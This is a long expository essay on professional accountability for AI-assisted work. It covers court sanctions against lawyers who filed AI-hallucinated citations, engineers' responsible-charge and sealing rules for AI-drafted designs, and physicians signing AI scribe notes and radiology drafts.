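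The second duty has caused the most argument. Opinion 512 accepts that a tool designed for legal work may need less independent verification, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. The Mississippi Bar's Ethics Opinion 267, also from 2024, allows the same.

Critics answer that experience with a tool is a poor guide to its reliability. A lawyer who rarely checks a tool's work will rarely find its errors, so the lack of known errors may only reflect a lack of checking. Even lawyers who do check can be misled when errors are uncommon. Suppose a tool gets one citation in 50 wrong, with each error independent of the others. A lawyer who checks 20 citations will find no errors about two times in three, yet a brief with 40 of the tool's citations has a 55% chance of containing at least one error.

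AI tools designed for lawyers offer little guarantee of accuracy either. In *Hill*, the firm had used CoCounsel, a legal AI product sold by the publisher of Westlaw. The firm's owner told the judge that he had read the accuracy disclaimer, but that the sales representative had said there was "no way" the product could hallucinate. A 2024 test of two commercial legal research tools found hallucinations in 17% and 33% of their answers. Those products have probably improved since.

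Defenders of the two opinions reply that lawyers do much more than cite cases. In Opinion 512's example, a lawyer uses a tool to summarize a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has compared a sample of the contracts with their summaries and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer does not have to read every contract. Nobody would finish the work if they had to read them all, and lawyers have always checked a trusted associate's work less than a new one's. Rule 11's standard also varies with circumstances.

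The reply works for contract summaries and brainstorming, where a few errors may not matter or someone will catch them later, but it is weak for citations in a court filing, since each one is a separate statement to a judge and can be looked up in minutes. Opinion 512 itself treats filings more strictly under the heading of candour. A California appeals court settled the matter for the state's lawyers in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), holding that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not personally read and verified.

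### What the signers did in *LNU v. Blanche*

The federal appeals court for the western states took up the same standard in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order of 3 June disciplining two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds. They represented a family seeking asylum. (LNU stands for "last name unknown", a placeholder in immigration records.)

Their firm employed law school graduates who were not yet licensed. An attorney prepared the statement of facts for each brief, and the graduates found the authorities and wrote the legal arguments. Sethi reviewed the drafts, and only his name appeared on them. Rounds argued the appeal. No licensed attorney read the cases cited. The two men told the court that they "do not normally vet citations used by the Brief writer", which the judges called "an extraordinary confession".

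The opening brief cited two cases that never existed, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real opinions that don't contain them. The reply brief misdescribed other real cases. It cited one on how to judge an asylum seeker's credibility, though that case was about a late motion. The government's lawyers flagged none of the fabricated citations in their answering brief. The court punished the family's lawyers even though the family won.

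Rounds noticed the two fake cases while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then filed a motion that called them typographical errors and offered real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Their volume and page numbers were different, and neither case supported the point. The motion also asked to change "affidavits" in the brief to "corroboration", perhaps because *Lai* does not mention affidavits. At the argument Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI. Minutes later, under further questioning, he conceded that someone might have. In their written response both lawyers accepted that someone probably had, and said they had not suspected it because the firm prohibited AI.

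The court punished them for signing and filing false citations, not for using AI. It held that a lawyer breaks the rules at that point, whether a false citation came from software, a graduate or the lawyer. A committee note to the court's rules, dated December 2025, describes the signature as "an attestation that the signer has reviewed the filing". The judges took that to cover the cited authorities as well as the text. Sethi's attestation was false whatever the graduates had done, and the ban on AI did not help him.

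The Ninth Circuit says that whoever submits a filing must read the authorities, which seems stricter than Rule 11. A partner charged under Rule 11 could at least argue that having a good associate read the cases was a reasonable inquiry. The firm's remedy was to hire a licensed attorney to read every brief the graduates write. The order leaves open whether that is enough if Sethi signs without reading the cases himself.

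The judges also suggested the arrangement may have broken California's rules on supervising nonlawyers and on practising law without a licence. A lawyer may use an unlicensed person's preparatory work only if it merges into the lawyer's own finished product. The court thought the work could not merge when the lawyers hadn't read the cases. An AI draft presumably has to pass the same test, which requires more than proofreading.

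Each lawyer had to pay $2,500 and lost the right to practise before the court for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, to opposing counsel and to the judge in every pending case. For two years, every filing by any attorney at the firm must include a statement, under penalty of perjury, of whether anyone used generative AI and, if so, which tool. The signing attorney must certify that they personally reviewed the filing and that all citations and quotations refer to existing authority.

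The last phrase is surprisingly narrow, because a lawyer at the firm could truthfully swear that every case exists without having checked what any of them held. Elsewhere in the order, the judges warn that real cases cited for points they don't support may do more damage in the long run than invented ones. The general duty to read the cases still applies, but it isn't part of the oath.

### Paying for the error or for the cover-up

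The court said that the lawyers might have received lesser sanctions if they had admitted the AI use and apologized in their first motion, and that the discipline was severe because of their lack of candour. The treatment of Rounds supports this explanation. He received the same fine and suspension as Sethi, although he had not signed the briefs and the court found that he had violated only the duty of candour.

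Four months earlier, Elrod (2026) reached a similar view in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The appeal was about whether a lawyer had investigated a client's claims before suing. Heather Hersh, from the same firm, signed a reply brief in which the court found 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misrepresentations of law or fact.

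When the court asked her to explain, Hersh said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The court didn't believe her and asked further questions. She then named several legal databases. The judges checked the case summaries in the ones that publish them and didn't find the quotations. Two other products on her list were generative AI tools. She eventually admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court didn't believe that either. It fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming.

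| Lawyer | What was wrong with the filing | Response to the court | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi, *LNU* | Invented cases, misattributed quotations, misdescribed cases | Called the invented cases typographical errors | $2,500 and six-month suspension |
| Rounds, *LNU* | Same briefs, which he did not sign | Denied AI use, then called it possible | $2,500 and six-month suspension |
| Hersh, *Fletcher* | 16 fabricated quotations, five misrepresentations | Blamed public databases | $2,500 |
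| Aarons, New Mexico | Invented witnesses and testimony, misstated decisions | Admitted that he had checked nothing | $5,000, contempt and disciplinary referral |

Candour alone does not determine the penalty. Aarons admitted his failure but paid twice as much as Hersh, probably because he had put false testimony into a murder appeal. Remorse does sometimes go with a small fine. *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit* (Sawicki, 2025) describes an order that noted the lawyer's remorse, although the brief was full of false citations. But in *Disruptive Resources v. Ballistic Barrier Products*, Choe-Groves ordered a lawyer to show cause even after he had reported his own AI errors to the court.

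In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio* (2025), Oregon's Court of Appeals based the penalty on the number of fabrications, setting fines of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon then used this formula to fine a lead lawyer $15,500. The court also dismissed his client's claims because the evidence suggested that she had taken part. Under the same formula, Hersh would have been fined $16,000 for her quotations alone.

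In this small sample, whether a lawyer is sanctioned depends on the error, and how severely often depends on the lawyer's candour. This is sensible because only the lawyer can quickly find out where a false citation came from and whether the same drafter worked on other cases, so judges need lawyers to come forward. Sethi, for example, had filed briefs with invented citations in at least two other appeals. Lawyers also have complete control over what they tell a judge, which they may not have over a draft. The drawback is that two lawyers who skipped the same checks can receive very different penalties.

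### For and against certifying AI use

Some judges want lawyers to file a separate certificate about AI, though this may seem redundant if a lawyer's signature already certifies that the lawyer has checked the filing. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked what it wrote. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar rule for all lawyers and self-represented litigants appearing before it.

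The court received 13 comments on its proposal from judges, professors and practitioners, as Elrod recounts in *Fletcher*. Many commenters argued that existing rules already required lawyers to give courts accurate information. The court agreed, dropped the proposal and posted a reminder that lawyers must review their filings. Elrod adds there that the problem has since got worse, but still thinks the existing rules are "well equipped" to handle it.

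In *Dorsey v. Jones*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, Wright (2025) ordered a certificate that requires much more detail than the Fifth Circuit's proposal did.

| | Fifth Circuit proposal, not adopted | *Dorsey v. Jones* | *LNU v. Blanche* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | All filings in the court | One case | One firm, for two years |
| Names the AI tool | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies the passages drafted with AI | No | Yes | No |
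| What the signer confirms | A human checked AI text for accuracy | A human checked it, and the authorities support the points | The signer reviewed the filing, and the authorities exist |

The best argument for a certificate is that lawyers sign out of habit. A lawyer who signs several papers a day may not think about Rule 11 at all, but a sentence about AI reminds them to check while there is still time. A certificate also removes the excuse that the lawyer did not know the risk, and it makes dishonesty easier to prove because a judge can compare a specific statement with the facts without deciding how much inquiry was reasonable. The *Dorsey* version also shows the judge and the opponent where to look, as a detailed AI statement does for a referee.

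Opponents point out that errors matter whoever made them. A certificate that applies only to AI text implies that a graduate's invented citation is a lesser problem. It is also getting harder to say what counts as using AI. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, noted in a letter that common research tools now have AI built in that users can't avoid. The citation checker in his own chambers uses AI. Taken literally, a certificate that no AI was involved would be false for almost any lawyer with a modern research subscription. Requirements also differ so much from judge to judge that the law firm Ropes & Gray maintains a tracker.

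*LNU* suggests a more serious objection. Suppose the Fifth Circuit's rule had applied to Sethi's brief. By his account, he had forbidden AI at the firm and so believed that nobody there used it. He would have certified that no AI was used, and the part about human checking would not have applied. The false citations would have reached the court with an additional assurance. A signer can only certify how a draft was made if he knows, and signers who don't know are the most likely to file bad drafts.

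A certificate that the signer has read every authority cited would avoid this, because it covers what the signer did, whoever or whatever drafted the filing. In the Ninth Circuit a signature already certifies that, so the certificate would only make the duty more prominent and put the statement under oath. That may be worth adding a line to the filing, though it wouldn't stop someone prepared to lie.

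Courts can also require records of AI use. The judge in *Hill* has a standing order requiring anyone who uses AI to keep enough material, such as their prompts, to show that they complied with his rules. This doesn't catch errors before filing, but it gives the court evidence besides the lawyer's recollection, which was most of what the judges had in *Fletcher*.

### Where the chain of delegation broke

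Most of these filings passed through several people, and each had some reason to think that another had done the checking.

In *Hill*, an associate named Katherine Cervantes signed a brief that cited one nonexistent case and misrepresented another. Lenden Webb owned the firm and supervised her, and his name appeared in the signature block, but he had not read the brief. When the judge demanded an explanation, Webb at first assumed the order was not meant for him because he had not researched or drafted anything. He had trained Cervantes and worked with her for seven years. Her own checking failed, and no one did the second reading that should have caught the errors.

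Webb took responsibility and described the steps he had taken, which included flying ten staff to a legal technology conference in Boston. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted his explanation but noted "with some lingering concern" that he had described no procedure for checking citations himself. It ordered him to pay a $1,001 sanction personally. The court may have chosen that amount because California lawyers must report most court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar.

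Local counsel are a different kind of second reader. Lawyers from elsewhere can appear in a federal court for a single case if they work with a member of that court's bar. The federal court in Delaware goes further than most by requiring the Delaware lawyer to file all papers, under a local rule quoted by the blog IPDE. In the Delaware case where the local counsel escaped a fine, which Law360 reported in November 2026, the drafters' checking failed first. The local counsel was the last to handle the filing and had the authority to stop it, but he had little time to find out that there was a reason to.

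The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania treated a local lawyer, Jeffrey Goldin, much the same way in January 2026. Goldin had sworn to remain responsible for a New York colleague's filings, and he signed the defective memorandum with her. The judge found that Goldin had violated the rules but fined only his colleague.

Other courts have been less forgiving. In an Oregon case that The Volokh Conspiracy describes, the local counsel had to pay $14,205.66, or 15% of the other side's costs and fees, and must attach the opinion to any future request to sponsor an outside lawyer in that court. An Oklahoma judge told another local counsel that his name had given the filings "a presumption of legitimacy that they did not deserve". That seems right. Courts require local counsel so that someone they know stands behind the work, and a local signature that guarantees nothing is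 worse than no signature because the judge may rely on it.

A patent case in Kansas shows that several lawyers can sign a filing without any of them checking its citations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who had signed the filings violated Rule 11. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Judge issues public admonition 12000 sanctions for hallucinations* (2026) describes how they handled one of the motions. The drafter's partners never read it. An associate read it and made a few changes, but nobody had assigned him to check the citations. The local counsel looked it over briefly and relied on the others. The court released one lawyer from further sanctions and penalized the other four in proportion to their roles.

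Judges delegate too, and in July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that staff had drafted with AI. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both to explain. Neals, one of the judges, replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, against chambers policy. Until then he had stated that policy only orally. Wingate (2025), the other judge, who sits in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" for a temporary restraining order.

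Both chambers normally put drafts through several levels of review. Each judge said that an early draft went onto the public docket before that review. The letters, dated a day apart, contain the same sentence: "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The failure came at release, where nothing stopped a draft that had skipped review from going out with the authority of a ruling. Lord Justice Denning's complaint that anyone in the office could apply a solicitor's rubber stamp fits these cases better than the one he was deciding.

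Neither judge explained who released the draft or how it got past him. A lawyer who left out the same details would probably have faced more questions. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake. Justice Department investigators later found that he had deliberately concealed his use of AI. There is no sign that either judge concealed anything. Rule 11 covers lawyers' filings but not judicial opinions, and the senator who questioned the judges had no power to fine anyone.

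As a remedy, Neals put his AI ban in writing and says he strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff attach printed copies of all the cited cases to the final version. An invented case would be missing from the printouts, though attaching them doesn't prove that Wingate reads them.

### England: duties without a certificate

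English lawyers have no close equivalent of Rule 11. Parties or their lawyers sign a "statement of truth" on many documents, but it covers the facts, not the legal argument. Lawyers' duty not to mislead the court about the law comes from professional codes and their general obligations to the court.

The High Court applied those duties to suspected AI errors in June 2025, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which it heard together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, drafted a housing claim that cited five nonexistent cases. When the council's lawyers queried the citations, the law centre that had instructed her treated them as minor errors it could correct later. Forey denied using AI. The court concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it.

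In *Al-Haroun* the client, using AI among other tools, did the legal research that his solicitor should have done, and the solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 authorities put before the court, 18 did not exist.

An American judge could have sanctioned both lawyers under an objective test. The English judges considered contempt of court, for which the lawyer's knowledge matters. They found that Forey's conduct met the threshold for starting contempt proceedings, but chose not to start them because she was very junior, questions about her supervision remained unanswered, and she had already faced public criticism. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had not known that the citations were false, so his conduct did not meet the threshold. The court referred both lawyers to their professional regulators, which can discipline a lawyer for carelessness alone.

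The court also said that guidance on AI was not enough, and that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms had to take practical measures to make lawyers follow it. The judges added that, at future hearings of this kind, lawyers should expect the court to ask whether those leaders had done so.

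## What an engineer must control before sealing AI-assisted work

American engineers can usually seal a design only if they directed the work while it was under way, so an engineer could check an AI-drafted design line by line and still have no right to seal it. A lawyer, by contrast, can sign a brief that somebody else drafted unsupervised, as long as the lawyer makes a reasonable inquiry into it first.

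A seal is an inked or digital stamp that bears the engineer's name and licence number. The engineer normally signs and dates it too. Each state licenses its own engineers, and building officials generally refuse a permit for a large structure unless a licensed engineer or architect has sealed the drawings.

### Responsible charge

Engineers may seal only work over which they had responsible charge. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, publishes a model law that defines this as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. States write their own versions. Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a set of training slides from North Carolina's licensing board, lists what an engineer there must do:

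- control and supervise the work directly, with full professional knowledge of it;
- have the authority to change, reject or approve it, both in progress and when finished;
- know the project's scope, limits and special requirements personally;
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions;
- keep the calculations, drawings and other records;
- accept full responsibility for the result.

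According to the slides, "the burden for demonstrating responsible charge lies with you!" An engineer who supervised a design properly but kept no records could therefore struggle to defend the seal.

Supervising a design gives an engineer knowledge that the finished drawing leaves out. The drawing shows the size of a foundation, for example, but may not show that the designer guessed the strength of the soil. An engineer who directed the work will have chosen or approved that figure, but a later reviewer has to notice that there was a choice. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, requires the engineer to be active in the work "from conception to completion". Reviewing documents afterwards without having been involved in the design is not enough.

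Under Minnesota's rules, the supervisor is the person whose "professional skill and judgment are embodied in the document". If a model chose the structural system, member sizes and load path, it is hard to say that the document embodies the engineer's judgment merely because the engineer found no fault with it.

### Plan stamping and its exceptions

An engineer who seals work they did not supervise is "plan stamping", which NSPE treats as unethical. Without the ban, an unlicensed designer could pay a willing engineer to seal their work. Monitoring a project may not be enough to avoid the charge. In one case, an engineer had monitored the design of some equipment and knew who had done each part, but NSPE still found that "reasonable questions about design responsibility remain unanswered."

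The profession had to relax the ban because a senior engineer cannot draw everything. An early NSPE ethics opinion, Case 86-2, was strict about sealing plans that others had prepared, but a later one, Case 90-6, accepted the practice if someone had checked the plans. NSPE explains that the change reflected how engineers actually work and avoided setting "an impossible standard". Case 90-6 concerned computer-aided design, and its introduction predicted that artificial intelligence would come next.

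Utah goes further and allows some sealing after review alone. Its law, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, makes the engineer's duties depend on who prepared the work:

| Who prepared the work | What the engineer must do before sealing it |
|---|---|
| The engineer personally | Nothing further |
| An employee, subordinate, associate or drafter whom a licensee supervised | Assume responsibility for it |
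| Another licensed engineer or an architect, in any state | Review all of it thoroughly and make any necessary corrections |
| Another licensed engineer or an architect, in part | Mark the portion the sealing engineer is responsible for, then review and correct it |
| A person exempt from licensure | Review it thoroughly and make any necessary corrections |

No row clearly covers an AI system. It is neither a licensed professional nor an exempt person, so the engineer probably cannot rely on the rows that require only review. A Utah engineer would have to argue either that he or she personally prepared the design using the AI as a tool, or that the AI was a kind of drafter working under supervision. Either argument is easy if the engineer set the loads, chose the structural system and had the AI size the beams, but much harder if the engineer typed one sentence and received a finished building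 design.

North Carolina also has exceptions. ACEC, a trade association for engineering firms, summarises the board's guidance for an engineer who takes over another's sealed drawings. The second engineer can take charge of the whole design or seal only the revisions, provided that this is noted on the drawings. The guidance also lets an engineer adapt a standard design to a particular site after reviewing it. These exceptions limit what the second engineer answers for, and they work because another engineer has already taken charge of the rest, which nobody has done for an AI-generated design.

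### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring about 200. The collapse led to the best-known disciplinary case about what an engineer's seal covers.

One walkway hung directly below the other. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one. The nut under each beam held up only that beam's walkway. The steel fabricator wanted to avoid threading such long rods, so it proposed two sets of shorter rods, one running from the ceiling to the upper walkway and the other from the upper walkway's beams to the lower walkway.

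If each walkway put a load *P* on a rod, the connection under the upper beam originally carried *P*. After the change it carried 2*P*, because the lower walkway now hung from the upper one, although the total load on the ceiling stayed the same. Nobody at the engineering firm calculated this. The change appeared in the fabricator's shop drawings, the detailed drawings for making the steelwork, and the firm returned them with its review stamp. Federal investigators found that even the original connection would have supported only about 60% of the load that the city's building code required.

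Missouri's licensing board brought a case against Jack Gillum, his project engineer Daniel Duncan, and their firm. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed the connections. In 1985 a state hearing commissioner rejected that defence and found gross negligence, and both men lost their Missouri licences. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Gillum had not checked the connection himself, but Missouri law made him responsible for it because he had sealed the project's structural drawings.

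An AI tool could easily produce the same kind of error. If asked to simplify a detail or make it cheaper to build, it might change how the load travels and still produce a drawing that looks competent. The case also shows the risk of relying on responsible charge alone, since Missouri's rules let the board discipline someone but hadn't ensured that anyone calculated the load.

### North Carolina's guidelines on AI

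North Carolina's board has issued the most demanding American guidance discussed here. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, approved in July 2025, apply the state's existing rule on responsible charge to any project that involves AI. Engineers must direct the work in progress as well as review the final product. They may give the AI only data that a licensee has verified, and they should not use AI on projects outside their established competence. They must also keep records of the inputs, the processing methods, their assessments of the tool and how they validated its output.

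The guidelines also require the engineer to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program," which was not obviously part of responsible charge.

In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors describes AI as a tool like other software and concludes that its existing rules are adequate. Under the opinion, engineers who use AI should review the output to make sure it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles. An engineer licensed in both Texas and North Carolina could satisfy Texas with a careful review and still fall short of North Carolina's requirements.

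### Reproducing a beam

How much North Carolina's requirement demands depends on the design. Suppose an AI tool designs a steel beam to hold up a restaurant floor. The beam is 20 feet long and supports a strip of floor 10 feet wide. The floor weighs 50 pounds per square foot, and American codes commonly require an allowance of another 100 for the people and furniture in a restaurant. The load on each foot of beam is therefore 150 × 10 = 1,500 pounds. The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is greatest in the middle:

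*M* = *wL*²/8 = 1,500 × 20² / 8 = 75,000 pound-feet

The tool proposes a W14×22, a standard steel section that can safely resist about 82,800 pound-feet of bending if the floor braces it against twisting. The engineer can look up that figure in a steel manual, then check how far the beam sags, the shear at its ends and the connections that hold it up. These checks are routine work with a calculator, so reproducing the output takes little effort.

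Suppose the tool classified the restaurant as an office, for which the usual allowance is 50 pounds per square foot. It would design for 1,000 pounds per foot and a moment of 50,000 pound-feet, and it could propose a lighter W12×16, which resists about 50,100. An engineer who repeated the calculation with the tool's load would get the same answer and approve a beam with two-thirds of the strength it needs. The check therefore has to start from the building's actual use, which is a good reason for North Carolina to require control of the inputs as well.

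Larger designs are harder to check. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), a practice advisory from the British Columbia regulator Engineers and Geoscientists BC, mentions generative algorithms that optimise a design within constraints the engineer sets. Suppose such a tool tries 10,000 ways of framing a floor and returns the lightest. An engineer could not repeat the search by hand, but could enter the resulting layout into conventional structural software, with independently chosen loads, to check whether it is strong enough.

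Whether this satisfies the guidelines depends on what "the output" means. The engineer has confirmed by another method that the floor will stand up, but has not reproduced the claim that the layout is the lightest of 10,000. It seems better to read "the output" as a floor that will stand up, because the seal is there to protect the public, who don't need the lightest possible floor. But the guidelines also say that the engineer should be able to replicate the results, and a strict board member could take that to require arriving at the design, not just showing that it works.

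Checking an AI-assisted design by another method should be enough to seal it if the engineer supplies the inputs and the check covers every way the design could fail. At the Hyatt Regency, checking only the rods would have missed the connection that failed. A second AI model would not be enough as the other method, because the engineer must be able to work without AI.

Drainage gives a similar range of cases. For a small site, engineers often estimate peak stormwater flow by multiplying a runoff coefficient by the rainfall intensity and the area. With a coefficient of 0.7, rain at 4 inches an hour and 10 acres, the flow is about 0.7 × 4 × 10 = 28 cubic feet per second. An engineer can do that in a minute and then size the pipe with another standard formula. For a whole town, an AI model trained on thousands of simulated storms might predict flood levels almost instantly. The engineer could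 run a conventional flood model for the few storms that govern the design and compare the results. That leaves most of the AI's predictions unchecked, but the design does not depend on them.

The requirement would rule out a tool if no other method could reach or test its answer. Suppose a model predicts from patterns in sensor data that a slope will stay stable after heavy rain, and no physical calculation explains why. An engineer who based a retaining wall's design on that prediction could not reproduce the prediction by another method, however accurate the model had been in the past. The engineer could still use the prediction to decide where to drill for soil samples, and then design the wall from those samples.

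The drawback of this restriction is that it excludes AI where it might add most to existing methods. It also treats AI more strictly than ordinary engineering software, which routinely solves equations that nobody could solve by hand. The difference is defensible for now because nobody can trace the source of an error in many AI tools. Conventional programs generally apply published equations and give the same answer to the same input, which lets another engineer find out where an error came from.

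### The engineer who gave the design a cursory review

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered AI drafting in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case is an ethics opinion about an unnamed "Engineer A", and no one lost a licence as a result. Engineer A is an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor used to review drafts but has retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and designs for changes to the site's infrastructure. Engineer A uses unfamiliar AI software to draft both.

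Engineer A checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

The board found that Engineer A acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the plans before sealing them, although using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. It compared the AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the AI's output, and accept it only after understanding it.

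The board was more lenient about the report, which it said remained under Engineer A's direction and control because of the thorough review. This is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own position that reviewing work after it is prepared is not enough. The best explanation is probably that Engineer A had been involved throughout, observing the site for over a year, gathering the material and refining the prompts. If so, the review mattered less than the board suggested, and would not have been enough for an engineer who had never worked on the site.

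The board criticised the report's lack of technical citations. It also criticised Engineer A for putting the client's private information into open-source software without permission, which it considered equivalent to making the information public. The second criticism depends on where the software runs, since an engineer can run an open-source model on a private computer without sending the data anywhere.

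The opinion is inconsistent on disclosure. Its discussion says the AI shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to give credit, but its conclusion says Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it. Engineers who want a rule will presumably follow the conclusion, which gives them more freedom not to disclose AI use than most journals give authors.

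### Policy, proposals and opinion

The other engineering bodies agree that a licensed person must remain responsible, but mostly give less detail about how. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) states in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement, but does not specify what the engineer must check.

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at its August 2025 meeting, according to its newsletter, *Licensure Exchange* (2025). The statement requires independent checks of AI output before anyone uses it, and calls for clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. It also urges state boards to write specific rules or guidelines. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors circulated the text in January 2026. Its *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering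 and Surveying* (2026) tells licensees that the statement is not part of Idaho law or rule.

None of the 96 motions on the agenda for NCEES's August 2026 meeting mentions AI, but one in *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would define a seal as representing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". The wording is a little worrying, because an engineer can control a document without having controlled the work behind it. The motion only instructs another committee to amend the model law, and each state would then have to decide whether to adopt the change.

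NSPE holds that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would put some responsibility on the people who build a design tool, whom the engineer sealing the drawings can't supervise. NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), an October webinar, describes a working group that is exploring further recommendations.

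In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, proposes that firms start by using AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling before using it on anything they will seal. She also suggests that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool under proper oversight, not simply whether the engineer used it. Both ideas are sensible, but they are personal views that are easy to mistake for policy. The newsletter carries a disclaimer that its articles do not necessarily reflect NCEES policy.

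| Document | Force |
|---|---|
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, guidelines | Official guidance on binding state rules |
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, advisory opinion | Official guidance on binding state rules |
| NCEES, position statement | Policy of the national council, which states may adopt |
| ASCE, policy statement | Policy of a membership society |
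| NSPE, Case 24-2 | Ethics opinion from a membership society |
| NCEES, Cornett's column | Personal opinion |

### Discipline and forged seals

None of these documents reports that a board has disciplined an engineer over the use of AI, but that is only weak evidence that no board has. Evans counts 164 cases in North Carolina in the 2025 financial year without saying how many involved AI, and investigations there stay confidential until the board issues a citation to the licensee or acts against an unlicensed person. Design flaws can also take years to appear, whereas an opposing lawyer can discover a fake case citation within hours by looking it up.

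Boards report a growing problem with forged seals. Clients hire supposed engineers through freelance websites and receive drawings that bear the name and licence number of a real engineer who has never seen the work. Evans says that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) explains that the engineer often learns of the forgery only when a client or an official calls with a question. Records can also help an engineer show that he or she did not do the work.

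NCEES has set up a Fraudulent Seals Working Group (NCEES, 2026). One of its committees has discussed replacing the traditional seal with the kind of digital authentication banks use. That would help prove who sealed a drawing, but the engineer would still need the project records to prove responsible charge.

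## How clinicians sign AI-drafted notes, reports and decisions

In teaching hospitals, junior doctors write much of the medical record and senior doctors sign it. Under the signing rules, the senior doctor is expected to have taken part in the work, much like an engineer in responsible charge. AI drafts now go through the same signing step, although nobody wrote the rules with them in mind.

### Countersigning a resident's work

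A resident is a doctor in specialist training, and an attending physician is the fully qualified doctor who supervises. When a resident sees a patient, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, pays the attending only if the attending helped manage the patient and either performed the service or was present for its key parts. The record must show this, usually through an attestation that the attending saw the patient, read the resident's note and agreed with it apart from any corrections. Medicare's billing manual long gave examples of inadequate entries, including "Seen and agree" and a countersignature alone.

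The rule is looser in some primary care clinics, where an attending can supervise up to four residents without seeing every patient, provided the attending reviews each case during the visit or right after. Since 2019, a resident's or nurse's note has also counted as evidence that the attending was present.

In most radiology departments, residents interpret the images and draft preliminary reports, which certified radiologists then review, according to *RadCLARE*, a paper on software that looks for mistakes in radiology reports. The report becomes final when the senior radiologist signs it. Medicare does not pay for the interpretation on the basis of a countersignature alone. The senior radiologist must also state that he or she personally reviewed the image and the resident's report, and either agreed with the report or edited it. The requirement is sensible because someone who reads only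 the report can tell whether it is coherent but not whether it is right.

The federal government has enforced these rules. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania's physician practice paid $30 million to settle claims that included billing Medicare for residents' work without adequate evidence that attendings took part. Audits of other teaching hospitals followed.

If a radiology report carries only the senior doctor's signature, Medicare assumes that the senior doctor interpreted the images. An AI system doesn't sign anything, so an auditor would presumably take an AI-drafted report for the radiologist's own work.

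How well a clinician can check an AI draft depends on what the clinician has to compare it with:

| Draft | What the AI system works from | What the signer has at hand | What a full check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Audio of the consultation | The draft and a memory of the visit | The recording or transcript, and the patient's chart |
| Reply to a patient | The message and part of the chart | The message, the draft and the chart | The parts of the chart the system did not see |
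| Radiology report | The image | The image and the draft | The image, earlier scans and the reason for the examination |

### A visit note from an ambient scribe

An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a note from the transcript, often in about a minute. The doctor edits the draft and signs it into the patient's record.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the resulting 565 notes. The recordings used actors or scripts instead of real patients, so the researchers could compare every note with a full transcript. One AI model searched for possible errors, then two models from different developers tried to refute the more important ones. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors,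 and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many hospitals would have supplied names and dates. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. The remaining errors include some that could hurt people:

- One note halved the maximum dose of paracetamol that the doctor had specified.
- One recorded an aspirin allergy in a consultation about chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack.
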